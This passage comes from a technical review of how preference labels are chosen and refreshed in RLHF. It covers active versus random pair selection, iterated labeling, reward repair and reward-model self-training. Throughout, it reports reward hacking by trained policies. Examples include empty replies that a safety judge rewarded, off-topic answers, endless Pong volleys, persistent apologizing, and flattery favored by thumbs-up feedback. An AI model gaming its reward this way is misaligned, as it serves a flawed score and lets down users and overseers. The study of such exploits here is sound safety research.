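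On Cheetah, the resulting policies served both teachers at least about 90% as well as policies trained on the true rewards. One likely reason is that wasted labels mattered much less. Adikari and colleagues normally used 3,900 labels per teacher, while Hu and colleagues used 100 for their single-goal version of Cheetah. The true rewards were also simple. Speed and energy use depend on a few measurements, so a reward model may be able to learn them from clumsy movements and apply them to skilled ones. The refund deadline in the earlier shop assistant example would be much harder to learn this way.

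When Adikari and colleagues removed the exploration stage, the policies improved faster at first but ended with lower returns. This is some of the better evidence that a varied pool helps the final policy. But the policies also learned directly from the exploration data, so the benefit may not have come from the labels. The study didn't compare the fixed pool with labels on recent behavior.

The choice of pairs within the pool made little difference. Adikari and colleagues compared random selection with a rule that picked the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates. The uncertainty rule was consistently but only slightly ahead in five runs on one task. Segment length mattered more. With 300 labels per teacher, single-step and 35-step segments led to faster early learning, but 50-step segments produced the best final policies. A longer segment shows the teacher more behavior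 per label, so a team can increase coverage without changing which pairs it selects.

### Preferring pairs with a promising segment

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that favors promising behavior as well as uncertainty. Their robot learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan movements that look rewarding or would reduce its uncertainty. To choose which pairs of segments to label, the method uses several reward models, each of which estimates the probability that the first segment in a pair will be preferred. The pair's score is the average of these probabilities plus their standard deviation.

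If half of the models give the first segment a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the score is $0.5+0.4=0.9$. If they all give it 99%, the score is 0.99. The rule can therefore rank a pair with an obvious winner above one on which the models disagree sharply, although the label for the obvious pair should be much less surprising.

The rule nevertheless worked well on ten manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The success rate averaged 76.1% over training, compared with 69.3% when Nabail and colleagues removed the rule but kept the rest of the method. The full method did better on all ten tasks. More than a third of the average gain came from one task, Sweep Into, where success rose from 11.2% to 36.4% and results varied widely between runs.

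The rule also beat selection by disagreement and by entropy on the harder tasks that Nabail and colleagues used to compare them. Entropy selection had been one of the best rules for the walking robot in *B-Pref*, but it had a success rate of only 0.1% on one door-opening task.

Nabail and colleagues ranked candidate pairs from all the stored experience, so their results seem to conflict with the advice to use only recent behavior. But their planner had gathered much of that experience by searching for high rewards, so the older behavior may have stayed useful longer. They did not test a coverage rule. For two tasks with camera images, they encoded the images with a pretrained vision model, DINOv2, but did not use distances in its embedding to choose which pairs to label.

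### Random selection among a language model's own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison for language models. The experiments used online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new responses, a judge labels pairs of them, and the policy trains on the labels. All the labels were therefore on-policy, and the experiments varied only how the pairs were chosen.

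One rule picked pairs at random. The other, which Oh and colleagues call active preference learning, first kept the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest gap between the rewards implied by the policy. A large gap means the policy already clearly favors one response, so the second step hardly selects for uncertainty about the label.

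The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, as well as the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2, the safety-trained Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5. The prompts came from harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction datasets. Oh and colleagues ran each combination three times and measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the policy had lost general ability.

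The table shows some of the most informative results. Each cell lists the result for random selection first, then the one for active selection.

| Prompts | Judge | Policy | Win rate, % | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 / 66.4 | +0.5 / +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 / 75.9 | −9.6 / +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 / 97.4 | −12.4 / −0.4 |
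| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 / 72.0 | −1.6 / −0.4 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 / 49.0 | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 / 43.9 | +1.1 / −9.4 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 / 61.5 | −9.4 / −9.5 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of labeling and training compared with 9 seconds. The extra time is computing time, so it would matter less to a team that pays people to label, but the team would still need a better policy to justify it.

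Active selection seemed to make training more stable in some cases. On harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost a lot of accuracy with random selection under two of the four judges, but almost none with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models.

The instruction results make this conclusion less certain. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B collapsed under both random and active selection. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under active selection. Across all combinations, average accuracy fell by more than five points in seven cases with random selection and three with active selection. The variation between runs suggests that many of these drops come from a single collapsed run out of three, so the difference between the two methods could partly be due to chance.

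The collapses also give examples of exploitation. In one, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver's labels, and its average response shrank from about 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate against the starting model still rose above 70%. The safety-trained judge may have preferred empty replies because they are harmless. In another example, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with DeBERTa and then responded to a question about what naphthalene does by making a remark about an election.

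These exploits arose because the judge's preferences were wrong, not because of a gap between labels. The judge labeled fresh responses from the policy throughout training, so the labels kept up with the policy as it changed. On-policy labels can correct a reward model's extrapolation but not a mistake that the judge keeps making, and more labels from the same judge would have reinforced the problem.

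Oh and colleagues tested only this one active rule. They say they did not try diversity-based selection, including k-center, and their largest policy had 7 billion parameters. They suggest that random selection does well because the policy's own responses already provide diversity with little extra effort. That is plausible, but they would need to test a diversity rule to find out whether more diversity would have helped.

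### Why the results differ

The candidate pools and the timing of the labels differed so much that the experiments don't produce a single ranking of labeling rules.

| Experiments | Candidate pool | Best-performing rule | Timing of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref*, Quadruped | Stored behavior, including early exploration | Uncertainty | Every 30,000 steps |
| Hu and colleagues | Old and recent behavior | Random choice of recent behavior | Every 5,000 to 30,000 steps |
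| Adikari and colleagues | Exploration before training | Uncertainty, by a small margin | Repeated, from the same pool |
| Nabail and colleagues | Stored behavior from a reward-seeking planner | Predicted preference plus uncertainty | Every 2,500 steps |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh responses from the policy | Random choice, in most cases | Throughout training |

When the pool consists of the policy's own fresh responses, random selection picks each kind of response about as often as the policy produces it, so the density ratio from the earlier theory is close to 1. A more sophisticated selection rule can therefore improve on random selection much less than when the pool is full of outdated responses. Random selection could still miss a rare exploit at first, but if the exploit becomes common, it will soon appear among the labeled pairs.

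All of these experiments also kept adding labels during training. None tested a coverage rule under the restriction that makes diverse labeling most attractive, which is having to buy all the labels in advance. *LEMUR* comes closest with its fixed pool, but it normally chose pairs from that pool at random.

There is even less evidence about diverse labeling in embedding space. Only *B-Pref* used distance to choose what to label, and it measured distance between raw robot states. Its results are therefore weak evidence about a language model's embedding space, where distances reflect meaning.

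### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that chose examples to label for their coverage of a pretrained embedding space, trained a policy on those labels and measured where the policy's responses went. Of the methods described earlier, BAL-PM doesn't train a language policy, and ActiveDPO and OGC-DPO don't use a frozen embedding.

For text, the closest comparison may be *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025). It selects 10% of existing preference datasets using several rules, including random choice and DiverseEvol, a diversity method adapted from instruction tuning. It compares the resulting reward models on RewardBench and the DPO-trained policies by win rate. A win rate can show which selection produced better responses, but not whether those responses were close to the labeled ones.

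*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also compares ways of choosing response pairs, both for training reward models and for later tasks. Its two new rules favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, as does the second step of the active rule that Oh and colleagues tested. The new rules are not designed to spread labels across an embedding space.

The missing experiment would compare k-center and random selection using the same pool, frozen embedding and number of labels, with all labels collected before training. Researchers would then train policies on each set, embed the final responses, and record their true rewards and their distances from the nearest labeled examples. They would need many runs for each selection rule, because one collapsed run out of three can reverse the ranking.

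## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

A team that buys its labels in several rounds doesn't have to guess where the policy will go. It can train the policy for a while, see what it now produces and label that. The loop has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better.
3. Refit the reward model with the new labels.
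4. Train the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

This makes the location prediction unnecessary, because the labels come from wherever the policy has gone. The error and exploitation predictions still matter, because the policy keeps moving between rounds and the reward model has to extrapolate until the next labels arrive.

In the earlier example with ordinary, better and flawed answers, a random sample of 50 answers from the reference policy would probably contain no flawed ones. After training with $\beta=1$, a sample of 50 from the new policy would contain about 13 flawed answers. The team can find the exploit this way without an embedding, but only after the policy has learned it.

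### Early tests on robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players with such a loop. People compared one- to two-second clips while the reward model and the policy kept training. In a separate test with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues compared labels gathered throughout training with labels gathered only at the start, using 700 labels for each robot task and normally 5,500 for each Atari game.

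Using only early labels worked poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behavior changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behavior captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player probably loses many points and wins few, so clips of its play would show many examples of losing points and few of scoring.

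The test is better evidence against stopping labeling early than against choosing labels for diversity. All the early labels covered unskilled play, and a varied set that included skilled play might have done much better.

Christiano and colleagues usually chose which clips people would compare by training three reward models, drawing ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and keeping the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this led to worse policies than choosing pairs at random. They wanted to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in each label, and they call their rule a crude approximation of that.

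They also had to decide when to collect the labels. They collected some before training, on clips from an untrained policy, and the rest at a rate inversely proportional to elapsed training time, so each doubling of training time added roughly the same number of labels. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model from the start and left labels for behavior that appeared later.

### Separating freshness from quantity

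More rounds usually mean more labels, so an improvement over rounds could come from the extra labels alone. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. Each round added labels on the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. In one version, each new reward model learned only from the newest labels, and the policy restarted from the reference policy.

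The fourth-round policies still did much better than the first-round ones, although both reward models had learned from the same number of labels. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the true reward of the first-round policies fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies' stayed positive. This is good evidence that it matters which policy wrote the labeled responses. It doesn't show how best to use a fixed number of labels, because reaching the fourth round took 4,000 labels in total, and the main comparisons don't include a policy trained with 4,000 labels on reference responses.

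Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth.

Rounds can be much shorter. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, its method matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels of the starting model's responses. The method also chose which responses to compare using estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, so we can't attribute the tenfold reduction in labels to fresh labels alone.

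### Evidence from a chatbot in production

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers at Meta logged conversations with each version, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models and then trained the next version. They wanted to increase how many people used the characters and how much they used them, so success didn't necessarily mean a more helpful or honest chatbot.

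They tested each reward model on every batch of labels, including later batches. For static labels, annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation. For interactive labels, annotators chatted with the character themselves. For each batch, the table compares the last reward model trained without it to the first one trained on it.

| Batch (2024) | Static, before | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
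|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 18 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 18 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 29 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The older reward models were barely more accurate than chance on the interactive labels. Retraining raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points, with little loss of accuracy on earlier batches.

Steady policy drift, an obvious explanation, doesn't fit the pattern very well. The September reward model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches, so it got no worse as the chatbot moved further from its September version. The annotators' questions also changed, and the characters gained the ability to generate images. The compared responses didn't all come from the latest policy, since some came from a pool of models and others from prompts that asked a model to rewrite a response.

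Disagreement among annotators explains some of the low accuracy. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. A reward model that had not trained on these labels agreed with one randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and training on them hardly changed that. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. But noisy labels lower accuracy both before and after retraining, so they can't explain the difference of 12 to 17 points.

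A cleaner test would keep the same prompts and annotators and change only the chatbot version. The closest result comes from Hong and colleagues, whose reward models lost about four to six points when the prompts were familiar but the responses came from unfamiliar language models. Drift in the responses probably explains some of the drop at Meta, but perhaps not most of it.

Nie and colleagues also tested recent prompts in a live experiment. They trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts increased use per active user by 10.6% and breadth of use by 1.6%. Each prompt included the conversation so far, with the chatbot's own replies, so prompts can also change as the policy changes. This weakens the idea that a developer can cover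 them in advance.

### Comparing the current policy with a reference policy

Sampling both responses from the current policy can waste labels. In the three-type example with $\beta=0.5$, about 99% of responses are flawed, so 98% of pairs contain two flawed responses, and labels on those pairs can't show that people prefer unflawed ones. If the team instead pairs each new response with one from the reference policy, about 99% of pairs contain one flawed and one unflawed response.

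Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this kind of comparison. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a reward function that someone wrote by hand, such as average speed for the traffic simulator described earlier, where cars blocked the on-ramps. The method keeps this function and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

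$$\hat r = r_{\text{hand}} + g$$

Each round trains a policy on the current $\hat r$, asks for comparisons between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's, and updates $g$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}\;+\;\lambda_1\,\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{right pairs}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]\;+\;\lambda_2\,\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{wrong pairs}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

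Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two stretches of behavior in a pair. The "right pairs" are those the hand-written reward ranks as the annotator does, and the formula penalizes any correction to their rewards. For the wrong pairs, it penalizes changes to the reward of the preferred behavior, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the rejected behavior.

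Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 points for blocking the on-ramp and 6 for letting cars merge, and people prefer merging. Under the Bradley–Terry model, merging needs a lead of about 3 points to win 95% of comparisons. Ordinary preference training could raise the reward for merging to 13 or lower the reward for blocking to 3, and PBRR favors the second change. This is safer when the reference policy is mediocre, because raising the reward for its behavior would also reward its mistakes. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so later labels can raise a reward that was too low from the start.

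Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR with simulated preferences on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. They ran each method three times. After two updates, PBRR did better than learning a reward from scratch on every task except traffic, where the two tied. Once the label budget was used up, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and had more stable results on three.

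Like PBRR, Residual Reward Modeling learns a correction to the hand-written reward and labels the current policy's behavior, but it takes both sides of each pair from that policy and picks the pairs with the most uncertain outcome. It did worse than PBRR even after a large number of labels. Giving it PBRR's loss closed the gap in data efficiency only on the traffic task. Labeling the current policy's behavior was therefore not enough, and comparing it with the reference policy's behavior mattered too. PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network, so the reference policy didn't have to be good.

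The method needs a hand-written reward that is roughly right, which is hard to write for open-ended conversation. An existing reward model could perhaps replace it, but the experiments didn't include language models.

### Delays, narrow policies and mistaken raters

Annotators can't keep pace with a training run. The four labeled batches that Nie and colleagues tested are three to six weeks apart. The method from Asghari and colleagues would pause for annotators about 300 times while collecting 20,000 labels, which isn't a problem when a program supplies the labels but could leave expensive computers idle when people do. Longer rounds avoid these pauses but give the policy more time to drift. People also work at uneven rates, which Christiano and colleagues suspect sometimes concentrated labels in a narrow part of the game and made human labels less useful than simulated ones.

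An exploit can develop and reach users before the next labels arrive. One reward model scored version 12 of Meta's chatbot above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, while typical win rates were 50 to 65%. Another reward model scored it higher on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had entered a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat win rates above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions increased use again. This check is much simpler than measuring distance in embedding space, but it needs a trained policy.

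Collecting labels on an exploit also may not undo it. When Wolf and colleagues started each round of training from the previous round's policy, the average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds because the policy had become too predictable to recover. Restarting from the reference policy worked much better but discarded whatever the policy had learned.

A policy that has narrowed also yields less informative pairs. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard loop relies on the policy's own randomness for variety. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) warns that the policy may become less likely to produce responses with few labels before anyone learns how good they are. Zhang adds a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain given the labels so far,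 and the policy learned more from the same number of labels than it did with existing methods.

An experiment in *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much initial variety can matter. The researchers repeatedly let a simulated robot arm attempt a task, selected the attempts that best fit a preference and trained the robot to favor similar behavior. They started with two policies for moving a bowl to a stove. Each had learned from 100 demonstrations centered on a carrying height of 15 cm, but one policy's demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other's only from 14 to 16 cm. When the preference was for a higher path, the policy with the wider range reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate dropped to roughly 50%. The paper's comparisons with other methods don't show what fresh labels add,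 because every method received them in each round.

Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that the raters share with the reward model, such as the preference for flattery in the GPT-4o episode. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, and this is one likely source of the preference. The developers decided not to use models that predict thumbs-up as rewards in reinforcement learning, but they still used them to help select training examples.

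Collecting new labels may not keep a policy on course even when the labels are perfectly accurate. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a policy that had to find a single peak of true reward in a ten-dimensional space. Each round, the simulation added five new samples with their exact true rewards to a small neural network's training data and kept only the latest 50. The policy first moved toward the peak and then drifted away.

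Gauthier and colleagues explain that the policy's choices also determine what the reward model learns next, so exploiting an error can reinforce it. The problem was worst when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger models often avoided much of it. The setting was small and artificial, and keeping only 50 samples probably made forgetting easy, but the result is still a good reason to keep old labels when adding new ones.

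### Combining a diverse initial set with later labels

The loop needs some labels before it has a trained policy to sample from, and there is a good case for making this initial set diverse. The set only has to support the first round of training, so it needs something like the local coverage described earlier, not coverage of everything the final policy might do. Later labels can be collected on samples from the policy as it changes.

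Diverse initial labels can also correct errors that on-policy labels may miss. If the first reward model scores an excellent kind of response too low, training makes that kind of response rarer, and labeling later samples may never expose the mistake. The initial set should therefore include good responses that the first reward model might score too low, as well as suspected exploits.

Experiments with language models partly support this plan. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either responses from an existing dataset or the model's own current responses, and the same small reward model labeled both. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed set of responses.

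| First round | Second round | Llama-3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | Existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Existing | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Zephyr did best by far with existing responses in the first round and its own in the second. Llama-3 did best with its own responses in both rounds, and Phi-2 with existing responses in both. Sun and colleagues argue that a model needs diverse responses early in alignment and high-quality ones later. This fits the models' earlier training, because Llama-3 had already gone through preference training, while this version of Zephyr had only learned to imitate written examples. Phi-2's own responses may have been too weak for it to learn much from them. The experiment has only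 two rounds and one simulated annotator, so it is better evidence that the right order depends on the model than that any one order is best.

A single pair can also mix a response from the model with one from another source. *AIR* (2025) compares ways of forming pairs from eight responses, four from a Llama model and four from other models, with four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of quality gaps. Pairs that combined one of the Llama model's responses with an outside response beat pairs of only outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs of only its own by 2.56. This agrees with the PBRR result that the current policy's behavior is most informative when compared with something different. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also reports better alignment from drawing responses with equal probability from the starting model and an existing dataset.

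The evidence from robots is less favorable. Hu and colleagues found that policies did worse when some of the labels covered old behavior instead of recent behavior. However, labeling old segments left fewer labels for recent ones throughout training, whereas a diverse initial set does so only once. Wolf and colleagues found a clear benefit from keeping labels from earlier rounds, though their pooled set was also larger.

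None of these experiments used an initial set chosen for its coverage of an embedding space. The variety came from several language models or from earlier versions of the policy. Meta's pipeline comes closer to combining embedding coverage with repeated labeling. It embeds users' prompts with a separate text model, removes prompts that lie close together, and then adjusts the remainder to match real traffic or chosen targets. The embedding step spreads the labels over topics, and the repeated rounds keep up with changes in the chatbot's responses. Nie and colleagues don't report a version without the embedding step, so its contribution is unknown.

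## Correcting or penalizing the reward without new labels

The policy keeps drifting while a team waits for its next batch of labels. Several methods try to keep the reward usable until it arrives. Some update the reward model as the policy changes, using old labels or the reward model's own scores. Others leave the reward model unchanged and lower the scores that seem unreliable.

### Giving old labels new weights

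A reward model that is too simple to match the true reward everywhere has to compromise. Ordinary training makes it most accurate on the kinds of responses that are common among the labels, which usually came from the reference policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead refit the reward model to be most accurate on what the current policy writes. Their method, OCRM, keeps the old labels but multiplies the loss on each comparison by

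$$w=\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\;\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. A comparison counts for more if its two responses have become more likely.

Suppose the reference policy answers a refund question with a particular plain reply 50% of the time and a particular story 5% of the time. After some training, the policy gives the plain reply 20% of the time and the story 50% of the time. A comparison between the two then gets a weight of $(0.2\times0.5)/(0.5\times0.05)=4$.

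If these are whole kinds of reply, a comparison of two plain replies gets a weight of 0.16 and a comparison of two stories gets 100. Pairs of stories make up only 0.25% of the old labels but now carry 25% of the total weight. A set of 1,000 comparisons would contain only two or three such pairs, so one annotator mistake could change the reward model considerably. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. With a largest weight of 100, a team would need about 10,000 times as many labels to get the same guarantee as without weights.

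Weights can't help if none of the old labels are for stories. In theory, the method only requires the reference policy to give every response some probability, which language models always do, but a limited set of labels can easily miss a rare response, and the reward model still has to extrapolate.

Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights only in a toy problem, where the policy picked a point on a plane and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. Ordinary training improved the true reward at first and then lowered it. With OCRM, the policy came close to the best point after three rounds.

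For language models, they replaced the weights with a version that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison can have a weight above 1.0023. In the refund example, the weights of 100 and 0.16 become about 1.002 and 0.998. Weights can fall somewhat lower for responses that have become astronomically unlikely, but the reweighting could have had only a small effect.

Even so, the trained policies were much better. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset.

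| Task | Policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Most of OCRM's improvement may have come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from reweighting. After each round, OCRM measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run with the smallest model, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The remaining gain, which reweighting might explain, is not much larger than the variation between runs in the main experiment, and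 exponents up to 0.03 brought no consistent improvement. The results are therefore good evidence that the full method works, but only weak evidence that reweighting helps. Moving the KL reference also lets the policy move further from the responses that annotators saw.

OCRM adds little training time, taking 653 minutes instead of 549 for the smallest model. But it requires knowing how likely each labeled response was under the policy that generated it, which rules out many public datasets.

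### Training the reward model on its own rankings

The policy's hidden states change as it trains. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, pass them to the reward model so that it has some information about the policy's current condition. For chat, their method, R2M, works like this:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and R2M saves the last-layer hidden states.
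2. An attention layer uses the reward model's own summary of each response to pick out relevant information from those states, and combines it into a second summary.
3. The scoring layer turns a weighted average of the two summaries into a reward. The second summary's share starts at zero and grows to 30 or 40% before training is half over.
4. After the policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring of the eight responses as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. It trains the attention and scoring layers on that pair and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen.

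The new training pairs therefore come from the reward model's own scores, and no person or outside judge checks them.

Huang and colleagues had reason to think that the policy's hidden states would be useful. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight exploited and eight normal, then measured the cosine similarity between the responses' averaged hidden states. The similarity averaged 0.67 among exploited responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. This is further evidence that exploited responses can stand out, here in the hidden states of an ordinary language model. But a reader could already recognize these exploits, and the experiment didn't measure how far either group was from the labeled responses.

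They also describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy came to apologize persistently, and training collapsed. R2M's way of making training pairs looks poorly suited to this problem. If the most apologetic of eight responses gets the highest score, step 4 makes it the preferred example and widens the score gap between it and the lowest-scoring one. The hidden states may show that the response is unusual, but the reward model gets no label marking it as bad.

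Even so, policies improved when Huang and colleagues added R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares a policy's answers with a fixed set of answers, the win rate rose from 26.0% to 31.2% for a small Qwen model and from 30.2% to 38.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adjusting for length shrinks these gains from 5.2 and 8.0 points to 2.9 and 6.1. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

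The hidden states seem to matter. When random noise replaced them, the Llama model's win rate was 26.4%, lower than with plain RLOO. Updating the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings, without hidden states, gave 31.8%. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen model and 78.6% with Llama. Those comparisons had independent labels, so R2M did more than make the reward model agree with itself. But they came from an existing dataset, so they don't show whether the reward model got better at scoring exploits.

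Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses is risky because one response always scores lowest, even if all of them are equally good. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, give the example of a prompt asking for the topic of a passage about early color film. The answer "Color cinematography" scored 7.469, and "Color motion-picture photography" scored 7.719. Both are correct, but pairing them trains the reward model to prefer the second wording. When they trained a reward model on such pairs, without R2M's hidden states, its average accuracy on six benchmarks barely changed from 76.0%.

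Their own method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of the policy's responses. Training pushes scores above this anchor higher and scores below it lower. Early in training, SAVE ignores responses that score within about 1.1 points of the anchor, but it gradually relaxes this rule and drops it by the halfway point. If all the remaining responses to a prompt are on the same side of the anchor, SAVE skips the prompt. The anchor in the color film example was 5.375, so both answers counted as good.

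That anchor was a bad prediction of the group's average. If 7.469 and 7.719 were the lowest and highest scores, the average had to lie between them, and the anchor was more than two points too low. A perfect prediction would have put the two correct answers on opposite sides of the anchor. When Wang and colleagues replaced the anchor with the exact average of each group, the reward model's benchmark accuracy fell to about 69%. They conclude that a learned anchor is essential. One likely reason is that some responses always fall below an exact average, however good they are.

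SAVE raised average benchmark accuracy to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with a stronger one, compared with 76.4% from further training on existing preference data. With those policies frozen, SAVE reached 76.4% and 76.5%, so tracking the policy as it changed added less than one percentage point.

The effect on policies was mixed. SAVE raised the stronger model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 53.3%, and a fresh policy trained on the finished reward model reached 54.2%. SAVE lowered the weaker model's raw win rate from 24.4% to 21.6%, and R2M lowered it to 21.1%, although both methods raised its length-adjusted rate. R2M's large gains evidently depend on the setup. SAVE increased training time from 26 to 29 hours and peak memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes.

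Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning supplies useful training examples because it moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. This is plausible, but SAVE then uses the same reward model to label those examples. An overrated response will usually score above the anchor, so training will raise its score further.

### Penalizing disagreement and overlap

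Another approach is to accept that the reward model is imperfect and lower its less reliable scores. The most familiar way to find those scores is to train several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and see where they disagree. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) discuss three rules for combining the models' scores, which they credit to Coste and colleagues (2024): the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

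They show that all three are limits or approximations of a single formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the scores from $K$ reward models. To derive it, they imagine an adversary who can shift belief toward the lower scores but pays a KL cost for doing so. A large $\beta$ makes shifting expensive, so the result is close to the average. A small $\beta$ makes it cheap, so the result is close to the lowest score. For simplicity, they use the same $\beta$ that scales the policy's KL penalty.

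Suppose four reward models give a response 5 points and a fifth gives it 0. The average is 4. The formula gives 3.8 at $\beta=10$, 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and 0.8 at $\beta=0.5$. The variance rule with a matching coefficient gives 1.5 at $\beta=1$, but $-1$ at $\beta=0.5$, which is lower than any of the five scores. This happens because the variance rule is exact only when the scores are normally distributed. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71%.

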